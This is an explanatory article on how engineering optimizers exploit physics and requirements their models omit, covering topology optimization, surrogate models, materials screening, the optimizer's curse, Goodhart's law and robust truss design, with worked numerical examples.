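# What generative engineering design reveals about optimizers exploiting omitted physics

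## Engineering optimizers and the physics their models leave out

Engineering optimization uses a computer search to find the design that scores best in a mathematical model of a structure, device or material. In *Robust Truss Topology Design via Semidefinite Programming*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1997) computed the stiffest truss (a frame of thin bars linked at joints) for one stated load and a given volume of material. An arbitrarily small sideways push at one joint makes that truss give way.

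The truss is nonetheless the right answer to the problem as stated. The sideways push is an omitted effect, meaning a physical effect, load or requirement that matters in reality but is absent from the model. An exploit is a design that scores well because of an omitted effect or a numerical error in the model. The term does not imply that the software is cunning, since it only compares scores. A correction is any change to the model, the constraints or the test procedure that removes an exploit.

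### What goes into the search

An engineer who sets up an optimization supplies design variables, an objective, constraints and a model. The design variables are the quantities the search may change, such as the volumes of the bars in a truss. The objective is the number to minimize or maximize. Constraints rule out some designs, for instance by capping the total volume. The model predicts how a design with given values of the variables will behave, usually by solving equations of mechanics, heat flow or electromagnetism. The optimizer uses only these inputs, so it ignores anything else that will affect the finished part. It returns the best set of values it found, together with the predicted score.

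The simplest problems have only a few variables. *STORX* (Mirzendehdel and Suresh, 2026), a teaching package for structural optimization, includes a beam example with four: the size of a corner cut, the size of a notch, and the position and radius of a hole. An engineer can picture in advance nearly every beam that such a search could return, a safeguard that topology optimization lacks.

### Topology optimization

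Topology optimization means computing where in a given space to put material so that a structure performs best. The standard problem minimizes compliance, the work done by a load on a structure; lower compliance means a stiffer structure. The software divides the space into small cells, called finite elements, and gives each element e a density ρₑ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). In slightly simplified notation, the problem that Ferrari and Sigmund (2020), in *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization*, solve is:

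minimize c(ρ) = fᵀu

subject to K(ρ)u = f, Σ ρₑvₑ ≤ V, and 0 ≤ ρₑ ≤ 1 for every element

Here f lists the applied forces, u lists the displacements they cause, and the stiffness matrix K(ρ) relates the two. The volume of an element is vₑ, and V is the limit on total material. The product fᵀu is the sum of each force times the displacement at the point where it acts. In mechanics, compliance is strictly half this sum, but Ben-Tal and Nemirovski drop the half for convenience. Without the volume limit, the problem would be trivial, because filling the whole space with material gives the stiffest structure.

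Densities between 0 and 1 let the software improve a layout by small steps, but a half-dense element means nothing in a part made of one solid metal. The usual remedy is to make intermediate density a bad bargain. The stiffness of the material in an element follows the rule

E(ρₑ) = Emin + ρₑᵖ (E₀ − Emin)

where E₀ is the stiffness of the solid material, Emin is a tiny value that stands for empty space, and the exponent p is typically 3. An element at half density then uses half the material and supplies about 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the stiffness. Two such elements cost as much material as one solid element and offer a quarter of its stiffness between them. The search therefore does better by emptying one and filling the other, which is the reason that *Optimize Any Topology* (2025) also gives for the penalty.

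Each round of the search solves K(ρ)u = f, calculates how much the compliance would fall if each element became a little denser, and moves material towards the elements where it helps most. For a beam of 3,200 elements, Mirzendehdel and Suresh allow up to 300 rounds. The result is a local optimum, which is better than similar layouts but not necessarily the best one.

Some grey usually remains, and a final step rounds it to solid or empty, as *Diffusion Transformers with Hybrid Conditioning for Structural Optimization* (2026) describes. The rounded part differs slightly from the one the optimizer scored, and the difference can matter. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Topology Optimization and Multi-Physics* (2022), Ryan Watkins of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory described his team's attempt to optimize a bracket for a star tracker, the instrument a spacecraft uses to orient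 itself. His hardest problem was erratic constraint violations, which appeared when the team turned the optimized layout into real geometry.

### Generative design and surrogates

Generative design uses software to propose many designs from stated goals and constraints, either by optimization or with a learned model. An engineer can run a topology optimizer under many loads and volume limits to produce a set of candidates. *Optimize Any Topology* and *Diffusion Transformers with Hybrid Conditioning for Structural Optimization* instead each train a model that outputs structures directly.

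Learned generators can produce designs that are impossible to make. In *HFORD*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) design the tiny coils used in high-frequency chips, where different coils can have the same electrical behaviour. A network trained in the ordinary way to predict a coil from the desired behaviour tends towards the average of the valid answers, but this average may have a fractional number of turns, which no factory can make.

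A surrogate is a fast learned approximation of a slow simulation. Song and colleagues need one because simple formulas are inaccurate for such coils and full electromagnetic simulation is slow, while a trained network produces a result in milliseconds. Using a surrogate reduces fidelity, which is how fully and accurately a simulation represents the real thing. A surrogate has the same omissions as the simulations it was trained on, and it adds errors of its own.

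### Screening for new materials

Searches for new materials usually screen candidate crystals by energy first. Density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method, computes a crystal's energy from the kinds and positions of its atoms. The usual calculation assumes that the crystal is at absolute zero and ordered, meaning that each element occupies its own sites.

Bartel (2022), in *Review of computational approaches to predict the thermodynamic stability of inorganic solids*, explains how researchers predict stability from these energies. They first compute the formation energy, which is the energy of the compound minus the energies of the pure elements in it, divided by the number of atoms. If this is negative, the compound will not separate into its elements, but it may still separate into other compounds. To check whether it will, researchers use the convex hull, which consists of the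 lowest-energy combinations of known phases (a phase here is an element or a compound with its crystal structure). On a graph of formation energy against composition, the hull looks like a string pulled tight beneath all the points. A compound on the hull is predicted to be stable at absolute zero. A compound above it can lower its energy by splitting into the phases at the two ends of the stretch of string below it.

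Two invented elements, A and X, form three known compounds. Energies are in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom (meV/atom), and both pure elements have zero energy.

| Compound | Share of X | Formation energy | Best mixture of other phases | Difference | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₃X | 25% | −200 | −300 (A and AX) | +100 | unstable |
| AX | 50% | −600 | −275 (A₃X and AX₃) | −325 | stable |
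| AX₃ | 75% | −350 | −300 (AX and X) | −50 | stable |

A₃X has a negative formation energy but still fails the stability test. Its four atoms can rearrange into two atoms of pure A, at 0 each, and two atoms in AX, at −600 each, for an average of −300. Likewise, of the 85,014 compounds that Bartel took from the Materials Project, a large public database of computed materials, 46,582 have a negative formation energy but lie above the hull.

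AX₃ passes by only 50 meV/atom. For reactions that involve both compounds and a pure element, as the breakdown of AX₃ does, Bartel gives average errors against experiment of 73 to 90 meV/atom, depending on the version of the theory. When only compounds take part, errors cancel better and the average is 34 meV/atom. Because of these errors, and because unstable compounds sometimes last long enough to be useful, researchers rarely reject every compound above the hull. *Screening 39 billion protostructures for materials discovery* (2026) puts the usual cutoff at 50 to 100 meV/atom, so even A₃X might stay on the list.

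Temperature can change which form of a material is most stable. In a disordered alloy, two or more elements share the same crystal sites instead of each occupying its own. Suppose A and X can also form such an alloy with the composition AX₃, at an energy 40 meV/atom above the ordered crystal. The ordered crystal is more stable at absolute zero. However, random mixing in these proportions lowers the alloy's free energy, the quantity that decides stability at a given temperature, by about 0.048 meV/atom for every kelvin. Ignoring atomic vibrations, the alloy becomes more stable above roughly 825 kelvin, so a chemist who heated the elements to 1,000 kelvin would have no reason to expect the ordered crystal on the hull.

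In the nickel-palladium system, for example, *Machine-learning approach for the phase stability and mechanical properties of disordered alloys* (2026) finds only one stable compound on the absolute-zero hull, NiPd₃, and concludes that it is unlikely to be stable at room temperature or to form from a cooling melt. The hull can also mislead in the opposite direction, since chemists have made many thousands of materials that it classes as unstable. Researchers in the field know about these limits. The Materials Project's methods page, *Phase Diagrams (PDs)*, warns that the database's diagrams apply at absolute zero and will differ from those at other temperatures. Arróyave, Saal and Shin (2026), in *ORCHID*, write that the absolute-zero picture helps identify the competing phases, but that judging whether a compound can be made also requires considering its stability at real temperatures, the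 speed of the reactions and the processing route.

### Missing physics, numerical error and unwritten requirements

Missing physics is a real effect or load that the model does not contain, such as room-temperature disorder in nickel and palladium. Most topology optimizers, according to the National Academies, consider a single physical domain, so their models can easily omit relevant effects. For example, a model of stiffness alone would miss much of what the star tracker bracket is for, because the instrument's direction has to be known to within a thousandth of a degree and the different materials of a spacecraft deform unevenly in extreme heat and cold. A model can also omit loads. Mirzendehdel and Suresh warn that a design optimized for one load often performs poorly under others, and their package can minimize the average compliance over several loads.

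Numerical error is a different failure, in which the equations describe the right physics but the solver gets the solution wrong. The classic example is the checkerboard, a pattern of alternating solid and empty elements that density-based optimizers tend to produce unless corrected. A structure whose solid elements touch only at their corners would be weak, but the simple four-cornered elements in common use overestimate its stiffness, as Mirzendehdel and Suresh explain, so the optimizer keeps producing it. The standard correction is a filter that replaces each density with a weighted average over its neighbourhood, which sets a minimum feature size.

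Sometimes the model is sound and the solver accurate, but nobody wrote down a requirement that the design must meet. Mirzendehdel and Suresh optimized a plastic gripper with and without an instruction to keep the material along its circular edges, which the gripper needs in order to function. Adding the instruction raised compliance only from 0.32 to 0.33 of a reference value, but somebody had to know that the edges mattered. Manufacturability is another requirement that is easy to leave out. A University of Maryland team reported at the same National Academies workshop that the most promising of its optimized heat exchangers were impossible to manufacture.

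A remedy for one kind of gap may be useless against another. A better solver removes checkerboards, but it would not have saved the edges of the gripper or added the effects of temperature to a model that treats a crystal as being at absolute zero.

### Exploits and ordinary model error

An optimizer exploits a model when it selects a design for which the model is unusually wrong. A uniform error doesn't cause this. If a model overstates the stiffness of every bracket by 10%, it still ranks brackets of equal weight correctly, and the optimizer picks the same one it would have picked with a perfect model. When the error varies from design to design, a high score can come from a good design or from an error that makes the design look better than it is.

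Song and colleagues call this an "optimization illusion" when it occurs in surrogates. The surrogate predicts well on designs held back from its training. The optimizer then finds a coil that is predicted to meet the target almost exactly, but a full electromagnetic simulation shows that it misses by a wide margin. This happens when the search moves outside the region that the training data cover, especially near the limits of achievable performance, where engineers most want to look. Average accuracy on held-out designs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the selected design. A better check is to compare the model's error on the selected design with its error on designs chosen without regard to score.

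An exploit can produce a design that looks plausible. *Fidelity Regret* (2026), which studies the design of genetic circuits with simulators that need little compute, warns that a circuit can pass checks on its syntax and wiring while unmeasured simulator error misranks physically valid designs. The selected circuit could then work but be worse than another candidate.

### Measuring what survives

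When judging how much an exploit matters, it helps to distinguish several quantities. In an invented example, a bracket that weighs 1,000 grams has served for years. It is the baseline, the existing or human-made design against which an engineer measures a gain. An optimizer returns a 600-gram bracket that satisfies every constraint in the model. The claimed gain, the improvement over the baseline as calculated with the optimizer's own model, is 400 grams.

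The model omitted vibration, and in a fuller simulation the light bracket vibrates until it breaks. The realized gain is the improvement the same design shows in a fuller model or when built. Here it is zero, since a bracket that breaks saves no weight. The engineers add a vibration constraint and rerun the search, and the best bracket they find weighs 720 grams. The corrected gain, the improvement of the best design found after the correction, is 280 grams. The surviving share is the corrected gain divided by the claimed gain, both measured from the same baseline. Here it is 280 divided by 400, or 70%.

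The first design was worthless, but most of the promised saving was still achievable. A report that a design failed in a fuller simulation gives only the gain that design realized. It shows little about how much of the promised saving other designs could achieve until someone repeats the search.

Aliahmadi, Sheedy and van Anders (2025), in *Filters reveal emergent structure in computational morphogenesis*, point out that no manufacturing process reproduces a design exactly, so it is doubtful how well an optimized design predicts the finished object's performance. In their analysis of a beam, the material next to the supports was among the most important, while errors in some other places did much less harm.

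The gripper's compliance of 0.32 makes it about three times as stiff as the baseline, which is presumably the uniform grey layout from which the search began. The baseline cannot be a solid gripper, because the optimized one fills only 65% of the space a solid one would, and removing material cannot make a part stiffer under the same load. Relative to the grey layout, compliance falls by 68% without the edges and by 67% with them, so about 99% of the reduction remains after the correction. But nobody would build a uniform grey gripper, so this comparison doesn't show how much the optimization improves on a practical design.

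Tool-like AI answers a bounded design question and leaves people to decide what to build. Optimizers, surrogates and learned generators are all tool-like when engineers use them this way. The surviving share is relevant to the debate over how valuable such AI is.

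## Why the best-scoring design is often the most wrongly scored

Even if a model's errors average out to zero across all brackets, its score for the top-ranked bracket is too high on average, because overrated brackets are more likely to rank first. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

A simulation usually repeats the same error every time it runs on a given design, so averaging repeated runs does not remove the error. The theory treats errors as random in the sense that they vary from design to design, and nobody knows in advance which designs the simulation scores too high.

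### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler's first example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation s. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85s, so the option that looks best is overestimated by that amount on average. The expected overestimate keeps growing, though slowly, as equally good designs are added: it is 1.54s with 10 designs, 2.51s with 100, and about 4.86s with a million. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that if errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overestimate among N candidates is at most 2s√(ln N).

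Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the curse requires only unbiased estimates, not normal distributions. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best design, but its true value is no higher. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best design's overestimate, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

When all the designs are equally good, the curse makes the engineer expect too much of the chosen one, but no other choice would have been better. When the designs differ, errors can also lead the engineer to choose a worse design, although this is less likely when the differences are large. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values. When the gaps are one standard deviation of the error, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 standard deviations.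 When the gaps are three, these figures are 98% and 0.07 standard deviations. The original paper gave the overestimate for the smaller gap as 0.22 standard deviations because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

### How much of the claimed gain is real

Let G be a design's true gain over the average design, which is the baseline for now. The model's score is M = G + E, where E is the error. Across the candidates, G and E are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations t and s, respectively. They are independent of each other and from design to design.

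The variance of the scores is t² + s², and the covariance of G with M is t². For normal variables, the expected value of G at a given score is the covariance divided by the variance, times the score:

E[G | M = m] = m · t² / (t² + s²)

This also holds for the winner, because the other designs' scores carry no information about the winner's error. On average, the realized gain is therefore t²/(t² + s²) times the claimed gain.

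Let k be the expected maximum of n standard normal numbers, which is 2.51 for n = 100. The claimed gain is then k√(t² + s²) on average. A perfect model would rank the same designs by G alone, and its winner would gain kt on average. The surviving share when a correction removes all of the error is the ratio of these two gains, t/√(t² + s²).

| Spread of error | Realized gain / claimed gain | Surviving share with a perfect model |
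|---|---|---|
| s = t/2 | 80% | 89% |
| s = t | 50% | 71% |
| s = 2t | 20% | 45% |

The last column is the square root of the one before it, so in this setting a design that falls short of its predicted performance always falls short of what a better model could find too. Take 100 candidate brackets, with t and s both equal to 20 grams of weight saved. On average, the optimizer's chosen bracket has a predicted saving of 71 grams but really saves 35, while the best of the 100 saves 50. Ma and Zhao call the 15-gram gap between the best bracket and the chosen one regret. When the loss comes from using a simulator that takes little compute, it is known as fidelity regret.

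These percentages depend on the baseline, and the same model errors look much worse when the baseline is a good human design. If the existing bracket is 20 grams lighter than the average candidate, and the model scores it correctly, every gain shrinks by 20 grams. The claimed gain falls to 51 grams, the realized gain to 15 and the perfect model's gain to 30. Only 30% of the claimed gain is then real, and the surviving share is 59%.

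The number of designs cancels out of both ratios when the baseline is the average design. A wider search increases the overestimate in grams, but it also increases the true gain by the same proportion, so under these assumptions more searching never does harm.

The ratio t²/(t² + s²) predates the optimizer's curse. Animal and plant breeders use it to predict how much of the advantage of selected parents will appear in their offspring. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a version of it on language models that rewrite their own instructions. They chose the best rewrite on a small set of test questions and then measured it on other questions. With spreads estimated from the same runs, the formula's predictions of the share of the advantage that would persist were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points, and they were too high where the true effects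 were heavy-tailed. With 16 test questions, the winners kept between 1% and 51% of their measured advantage, depending on the model and task. The test did not involve engineering, but it suggests that the formula works tolerably well once both spreads have been measured.

Smith and Winkler recommend treating scores skeptically and combining them with prior expectations, which here means multiplying every score by t²/(t² + s²). Ben-Haim asks where the analyst is supposed to get the probability distributions this requires. Multiplying every score by the same factor also leaves the ranking unchanged, so the remedy corrects the overstated score but does not find a better bracket. It can change which design is chosen only if the analyst knows that the model is less reliable for some designs than for others.

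### Shared errors and errors tied to quality

An error that all the candidates share does not contribute to the curse. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, where an analyst is equally likely to estimate each one too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, so the selected estimate is too high on average. If the errors always agree, the selected estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the bias disappears. Hu and Tang accordingly separate the shared error from the error that differs between candidates, and include only the latter in their version of the ratio. A shared error can still distort the claimed gain if it doesn't affect the baseline, for instance when engineers weigh the old bracket on a scale and take the new one's weight from the model.

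Errors can also depend on how good a design really is. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the realized share for normal variables when true quality and error have covariance c:

(t² + c) / (t² + s² + 2c)

They assume that quality varies more than error. With t² = 4 and s² = 1, the share is 80% if quality and error are independent. It falls to 71% if the model tends to overrate the better designs (c = 1). It rises to 100% if the model tends to overrate the worse ones (c = −1), because a good design then has to overcome an unfavourable error to score well.

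When error varies more than quality and the model overrates worse designs, the top-scoring designs can be worse than average. This happens with t² = 1, s² = 4 and c = −1.5, where the same expression gives −25%. An omitted effect could plausibly produce this pattern. Suppose a model rewards thin bars for their low weight but omits buckling, the sudden sideways bending of a slender part under compression. The thinnest bars then get the best scores and the largest errors, and are also the most likely to fail.

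### Heavy-tailed errors

If errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that a very high score usually reflects both real quality and some favorable error. Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values much more often. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, explains that if both quality and error have heavy tails, a huge score almost always comes from one or the other rather than from a moderate amount of each. If error has the heavier tail, the score almost always comes from error.

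The companion post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proves that when error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the required score eventually brings the expected quality of the designs that reach it back to the average of all designs. The search is then no better than random choice. It cannot do worse while error and quality remain independent, because for any given error, higher quality makes the required score easier to reach. Without independence it can do worse, even if the model is unbiased at every level of quality.

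*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough rule for thick-tailed errors. If scores and true quality have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. An optimizer that returns one design out of thousands is far more selective than the top 1%.

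The shape of the error's tail is therefore crucial, and it has to be measured. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured it for reward models, the learned scorers used in training language models, and found results consistent with light tails. That finding does not extend to a solver that occasionally returns an absurd number. A simple defence is to reject impossible scores. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for designing aircraft wings, rejects any lift-to-drag ratio above 40; the highest in its source data is 29.4. This ceiling removes the most extreme errors but leaves those that look plausible.

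### Goodhart's law and the edge of the model's range

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people target it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, two of which fit engineering optimizers especially well.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its error. In a simple model, the score is true quality plus normally distributed noise, so this is the same effect as the optimizer's curse. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes designs into a region where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. In engineering terms, the search has left the range in which the model is valid.

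Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The model may be a simplification that fits ordinary cases, such as a low-degree polynomial whose missing terms are small until the search reaches designs where they are large. Or the system itself may behave differently past some boundary, as it does when a structure buckles. An optimizer can make buckling worse by bringing several ways of buckling to the same load, which is called coincident buckling.

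(The other two mechanisms are causal, where acting on a measure changes the system behind it, as when many windmills slow the wind they were built to catch, and adversarial, where another agent pursues goals of its own. An optimizer that merely compares scores is not such an agent.)

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The kind of Bayesian reasoning Smith and Winkler recommend can deal with the regressional form. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because data from ordinary designs may contain no sign of it.

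A counterexample posted under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* shows how error that varies in size between designs can mislead a search, even if the error has light tails and averages zero everywhere. True quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model scores designs perfectly if their quality is more than one standard deviation from the mean, and scores the rest with an error whose standard deviation is 2. Only about one design in a billion is good enough to earn a score of 6 or more, but about one in 800 is a mediocre design that reaches that score through a large error. The top-scoring design will therefore almost certainly be mediocre, and pushing for higher scores does not help, since none of the designs scored with error has a quality above 1.

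Learned surrogates have regions like this wherever their training data are thin. Yang and colleagues trained standard classifiers to predict which wings would make the high-fidelity simulation fail. On the source data, the classifiers ranked a failing wing as riskier than a successful one 65 to 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On wings that optimizers proposed, the figure ranged from 41 to 75%, so some classifiers did worse than guessing. The surrogate, trained only on successful simulations, often predicted strong scores in regions where the high-fidelity simulation was unreliable.

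*Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) traces a failed search to the same cause. A low-compute surrogate did much worse at finding designs that block a band of frequencies than designs that pass one. The suggested reason is that band-passing designs are more common in the design space. The search became considerably more robust when it was no longer steered towards the best design found so far, which supports the view that the supposed best design was often badly scored.

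Ma and Zhao show that if a surrogate badly overrates a fraction p of all designs, the chance that the top-scoring design in a pool of N is one of them can be on the order of Np, capped at 1. If one design in 1,000 is badly overrated, a check on 50 random designs will probably find nothing wrong, but a search over several thousand could select an overrated design almost every time. Ma and Zhao also prove that a surrogate can fit the data almost perfectly overall and still rank the worst candidate first. They recommend drawing many pools, using the surrogate to select a winner from each, and testing only the winners. Guaranteeing a failure rate below r this way takes a number of tests proportional to 1/r, while testing random designs takes at least on the order of N/r.

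### A theorem about omitted attributes

An objective can be wrong in a more systematic way, by leaving out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case for AI systems in general. In its model, the world has L attributes, and people's utility U rises whenever any of them rises. A constraint C limits the feasible states, and raising any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The optimizer's objective rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest, and the optimizer maximizes this objective within the constraint.

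If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. As long as one is above its minimum, the optimizer can lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so the process has not settled.

That alone isn't necessarily a disaster, since the lowest value might be tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which it is. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, fully optimizing the incomplete objective pushes utility below any given level, however low.

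The proof uses the same trade. It starts from the highest-scoring feasible state with utility of at least u. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly frees resources that raise the score further. The new state scores higher than every feasible state with utility of at least u, so its own utility must be below u. The optimizer's final state scores at least as high, so its utility is also below u.

The size of the loss depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, utility is the sum of four attributes whose squares may add up to at most 100. The best state sets each to 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only two of them and none can fall below zero, the optimizer sets those two to about 7.1 and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. Utility is then 29% lower, whereas the theorem allows unlimited loss when the floor is low enough.

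Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies can work. One is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. The other is to revise the objective repeatedly, each time including the attributes that currently matter most. The second remedy works only if the optimizer moves in small steps and does not waste resources. If it did waste resources, it could ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in the score, and the safest policy would be to switch it off at once. Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state if utility and the constraint are suitably curved. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not establish how much utility either remedy produces alone.

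Engineers use practical versions of both. The instruction to keep material along the edges of Mirzendehdel and Suresh's gripper held fixed a function that the model left out. Engineers revise the objective when they add a vibration constraint after a failed check and run the search again.

### Whether engineering problems fit the theorem

The most important assumption is that the omitted property competes with the modeled one for the same resources. This holds for Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's truss, where bars that would resist a sideways push use up material, and an optimizer given only the stated load puts all the material elsewhere. Buckling resistance often competes in a similar way, because a bar thin enough to save weight may be too slender to carry compression.

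Other omitted properties improve along with the score. A structure's natural frequency depends on its stiffness divided by its mass, so a search for greater stiffness at fixed weight will often raise the frequency too. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objects that the theorem rules out such changes by assuming that every improvement makes something else worse. The objection is strongest when the starting design is poor. Once a design has reached the limit of what the material can do, improving one valued property does worsen another, but an ordinary bracket may be far from that limit.

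Engineering requirements also tend to have thresholds, whereas the theorem assumes that more of every attribute is always better. A bracket that must survive a certain vibration gains little from surviving ten times as much. An optimizer can remove this excess strength without harm until it crosses the threshold. The loss may then be sudden, but it is usually limited, since a bracket that breaks on the test bench is worth nothing and the engineers can go back to the old one. A break in an aircraft would be much worse, so the size of the possible loss depends partly on whether anyone tests the part before using it.

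The theorem fits materials screening poorly, because a search doesn't lower the calculated energy by using up disorder in the crystal. A screening program that ignores disorder makes errors that vary from compound to compound. This is closer to the optimizer's curse, or to extremal Goodhart if the search favours unfamiliar chemistry.

The simple formula leaves 99% of the claimed gain intact if the spread of error is a tenth of the spread in quality, but only 20% if the spread of error is twice the spread in quality. Only measurements of the designs that optimizers actually select can show which figure is closer for trusses, wings or crystals.

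## Optimized structures and airfoils recalculated with the missing effects

An engineer can check an optimized design by recalculating it with a fuller model. Researchers who have done this for trusses, plates and small mechanisms often found that the original design was useless. Repeating the search with the fuller model usually produced a sound design, with a loss of stiffness that ranged from less than 1% to more than a third.

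### Trusses under loads nobody listed

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's truss has six joints in two rows, with joints 1, 2 and 3 below and 4, 5 and 6 above. Only joints 1 and 4, at the left end, are fixed. The stated load pushes joint 2 right, joint 6 left, joint 3 up and joint 5 down, each with a force of 2 units. The optimizer divides a fixed volume of material among the possible bars.

If bar i carries a force qᵢ and has length lᵢ and volume tᵢ, and the material has stiffness E, the compliance is

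c = Σ (qᵢlᵢ)² / (E tᵢ)

For given forces, this sum is smallest when each bar gets material in proportion to its force times its length. The forces themselves follow from the balance at each joint. Taking the distance between neighbouring joints as 1, the optimal truss has these bars:

| Bar | Force | Length | Force × length | Share of material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4 (tension) | 1 | 4 | 25% |
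| 4–5 | 4 (compression) | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| 3–5 | 2.83 (compression) | 1.41 | 4 | 25% |
| 2–3 | 2 (tension) | 1 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 5–6 | 2 (compression) | 1 | 2 | 12.5% |

The compliance is 16.000, and no other truss of the same volume has a lower compliance under this load. But the only bar that reaches joint 6 is horizontal, so nothing stops the joint from moving up or down. Any force there with a vertical component, however small, makes the compliance infinite. The truss has other weak points too, because its four free joints can move in eight independent ways and its five bars can resist at most five of them. The stated load does not push in any of the unresisted directions.

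Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's correction requires the truss to also carry a set of small "occasional" loads. They define the full set of loads as an ellipsoid, f = Qe, where e is any list of eight numbers whose squares add up to at most 1. This avoids listing a few extra loads by hand, which would require guessing the dangerous ones. The first column of the matrix Q is the stated load, and the other seven are loads at right angles to it and to one another, each a tenth as large. The set includes the full stated load, a load of 10% of its size in any other direction, and mixtures of the two.

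This set contains infinitely many loads, but a single condition covers them all. The worst compliance is at most τ exactly when the matrix

[ τI  Qᵀ ]
[ Q  A(t) ]

has no negative eigenvalues, where A(t) is the stiffness matrix of a truss with bar volumes t. The search then looks for the volumes that allow the smallest τ.

The corrected truss keeps the five original bars and adds three thin diagonals, 2–4, 1–5 and 2–6, which together use 3.5% of the material. It now has eight bars for eight possible movements. Its worst compliance over the whole set is 17.400, which is 8.75% above the original 16.000. Under the stated load alone, its compliance is 16.148, an increase of 0.9%.

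A truss's compliance is inversely proportional to its volume if all the bars thicken in the same proportion, so 0.9% more material would restore the original stiffness. Suppose an existing truss of the same stiffness weighs 1,200 kg and the fragile optimum weighs 1,000 kg. The corrected truss would weigh about 1,009 kg and keep 95% of the 200 kg saving. The 1,200 kg baseline is invented because Ben-Tal and Nemirovski compare their trusses only with each other.

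In a larger example, the optimizer designs a bracket-like truss on a grid of 81 joints, fixed along the left edge and loaded at the middle of the right edge. Its compliance under this load is 1.00 in suitable units. A load only 0.5% as large, placed at the wrong joint, produces a compliance above 8.4. Since compliance grows with the square of the load, the truss is more than 300,000 times as soft under the small load as under the stated one. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski kept the 12 joints this truss used and reran the search with the occasional loads included, which raised compliance under the stated load by 0.24%.

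The penalty was not always so small. The paper's last examples are towers with three, four or five sides, loaded at the top corners by forces that twist them. In one version the forces act together as a single load, and in the other each acts separately, giving the truss several stated loads. The table gives the worst compliance when occasional loads may reach 30% of the stated ones. In each row, the uncorrected truss has a compliance of 1 under its stated loads.

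| Tower | Uncorrected, with occasional loads | Corrected, with stated or occasional loads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sides, forces together | 67.8 | 1.003 |
| 4 sides, forces together | 109.9 | 1.003 |
| 5 sides, forces together | 24.6 | 1.002 |
| 3 sides, forces separate | 1.27 | 1.09 |
| 4 sides, forces separate | 37.7 | 1.29 |
| 5 sides, forces separate | 1.69 | 1.56 |

When the forces act together, the correction adds almost no material. The fragile and corrected towers have the same bars and differ mainly in how much material goes into the horizontal ones at the top. In the three-sided tower, the correction raises these bars' share of the material from 0.0012% to 0.1%.

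With five sides and separate forces, the correction seems a poor trade-off, since it makes the tower 56% more compliant under the loads it was designed for and improves the worst case by only 8%. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found it hard to say which kind of design was preferable when the forces act separately. As a compromise, they suggested minimizing compliance under the stated loads while allowing a worst case up to, say, 10% above the best achievable.

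### Patching the old design or searching again

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski corrected the bracket-like truss by keeping its joints and changing only the bars. In *Global Optimization of Robust Truss Topology via Mixed Integer Semidefinite Programming*, Yonekura and Kanno (2009) tested this shortcut against a search that could also add and remove joints. They began with three design problems, with 22, 51 and 67 possible bars. In all three, the optimum truss for the stated load was unstable, with fewer independent bars than possible movements.

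Under occasional loads of up to 10%, the worst compliance of the corrected trusses was 3.1% to 4.3% higher than the compliance originally calculated for the fragile ones. In the 51-bar problem, the full search raised compliance from 5.87 to 6.06, an increase of 3.4%, while the shortcut of keeping the old joints raised it to 6.32, an increase of 7.7%. In the 67-bar problem, the best corrected truss had an entirely different layout from the fragile one. These figures support measuring the corrected gain with a new search, since an engineer who only strengthens the failed design may overestimate how much the missing effect worsens performance.

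A complete search takes more computing, however. The 67-bar problem took 3.8 seconds without occasional loads and about four hours with them.

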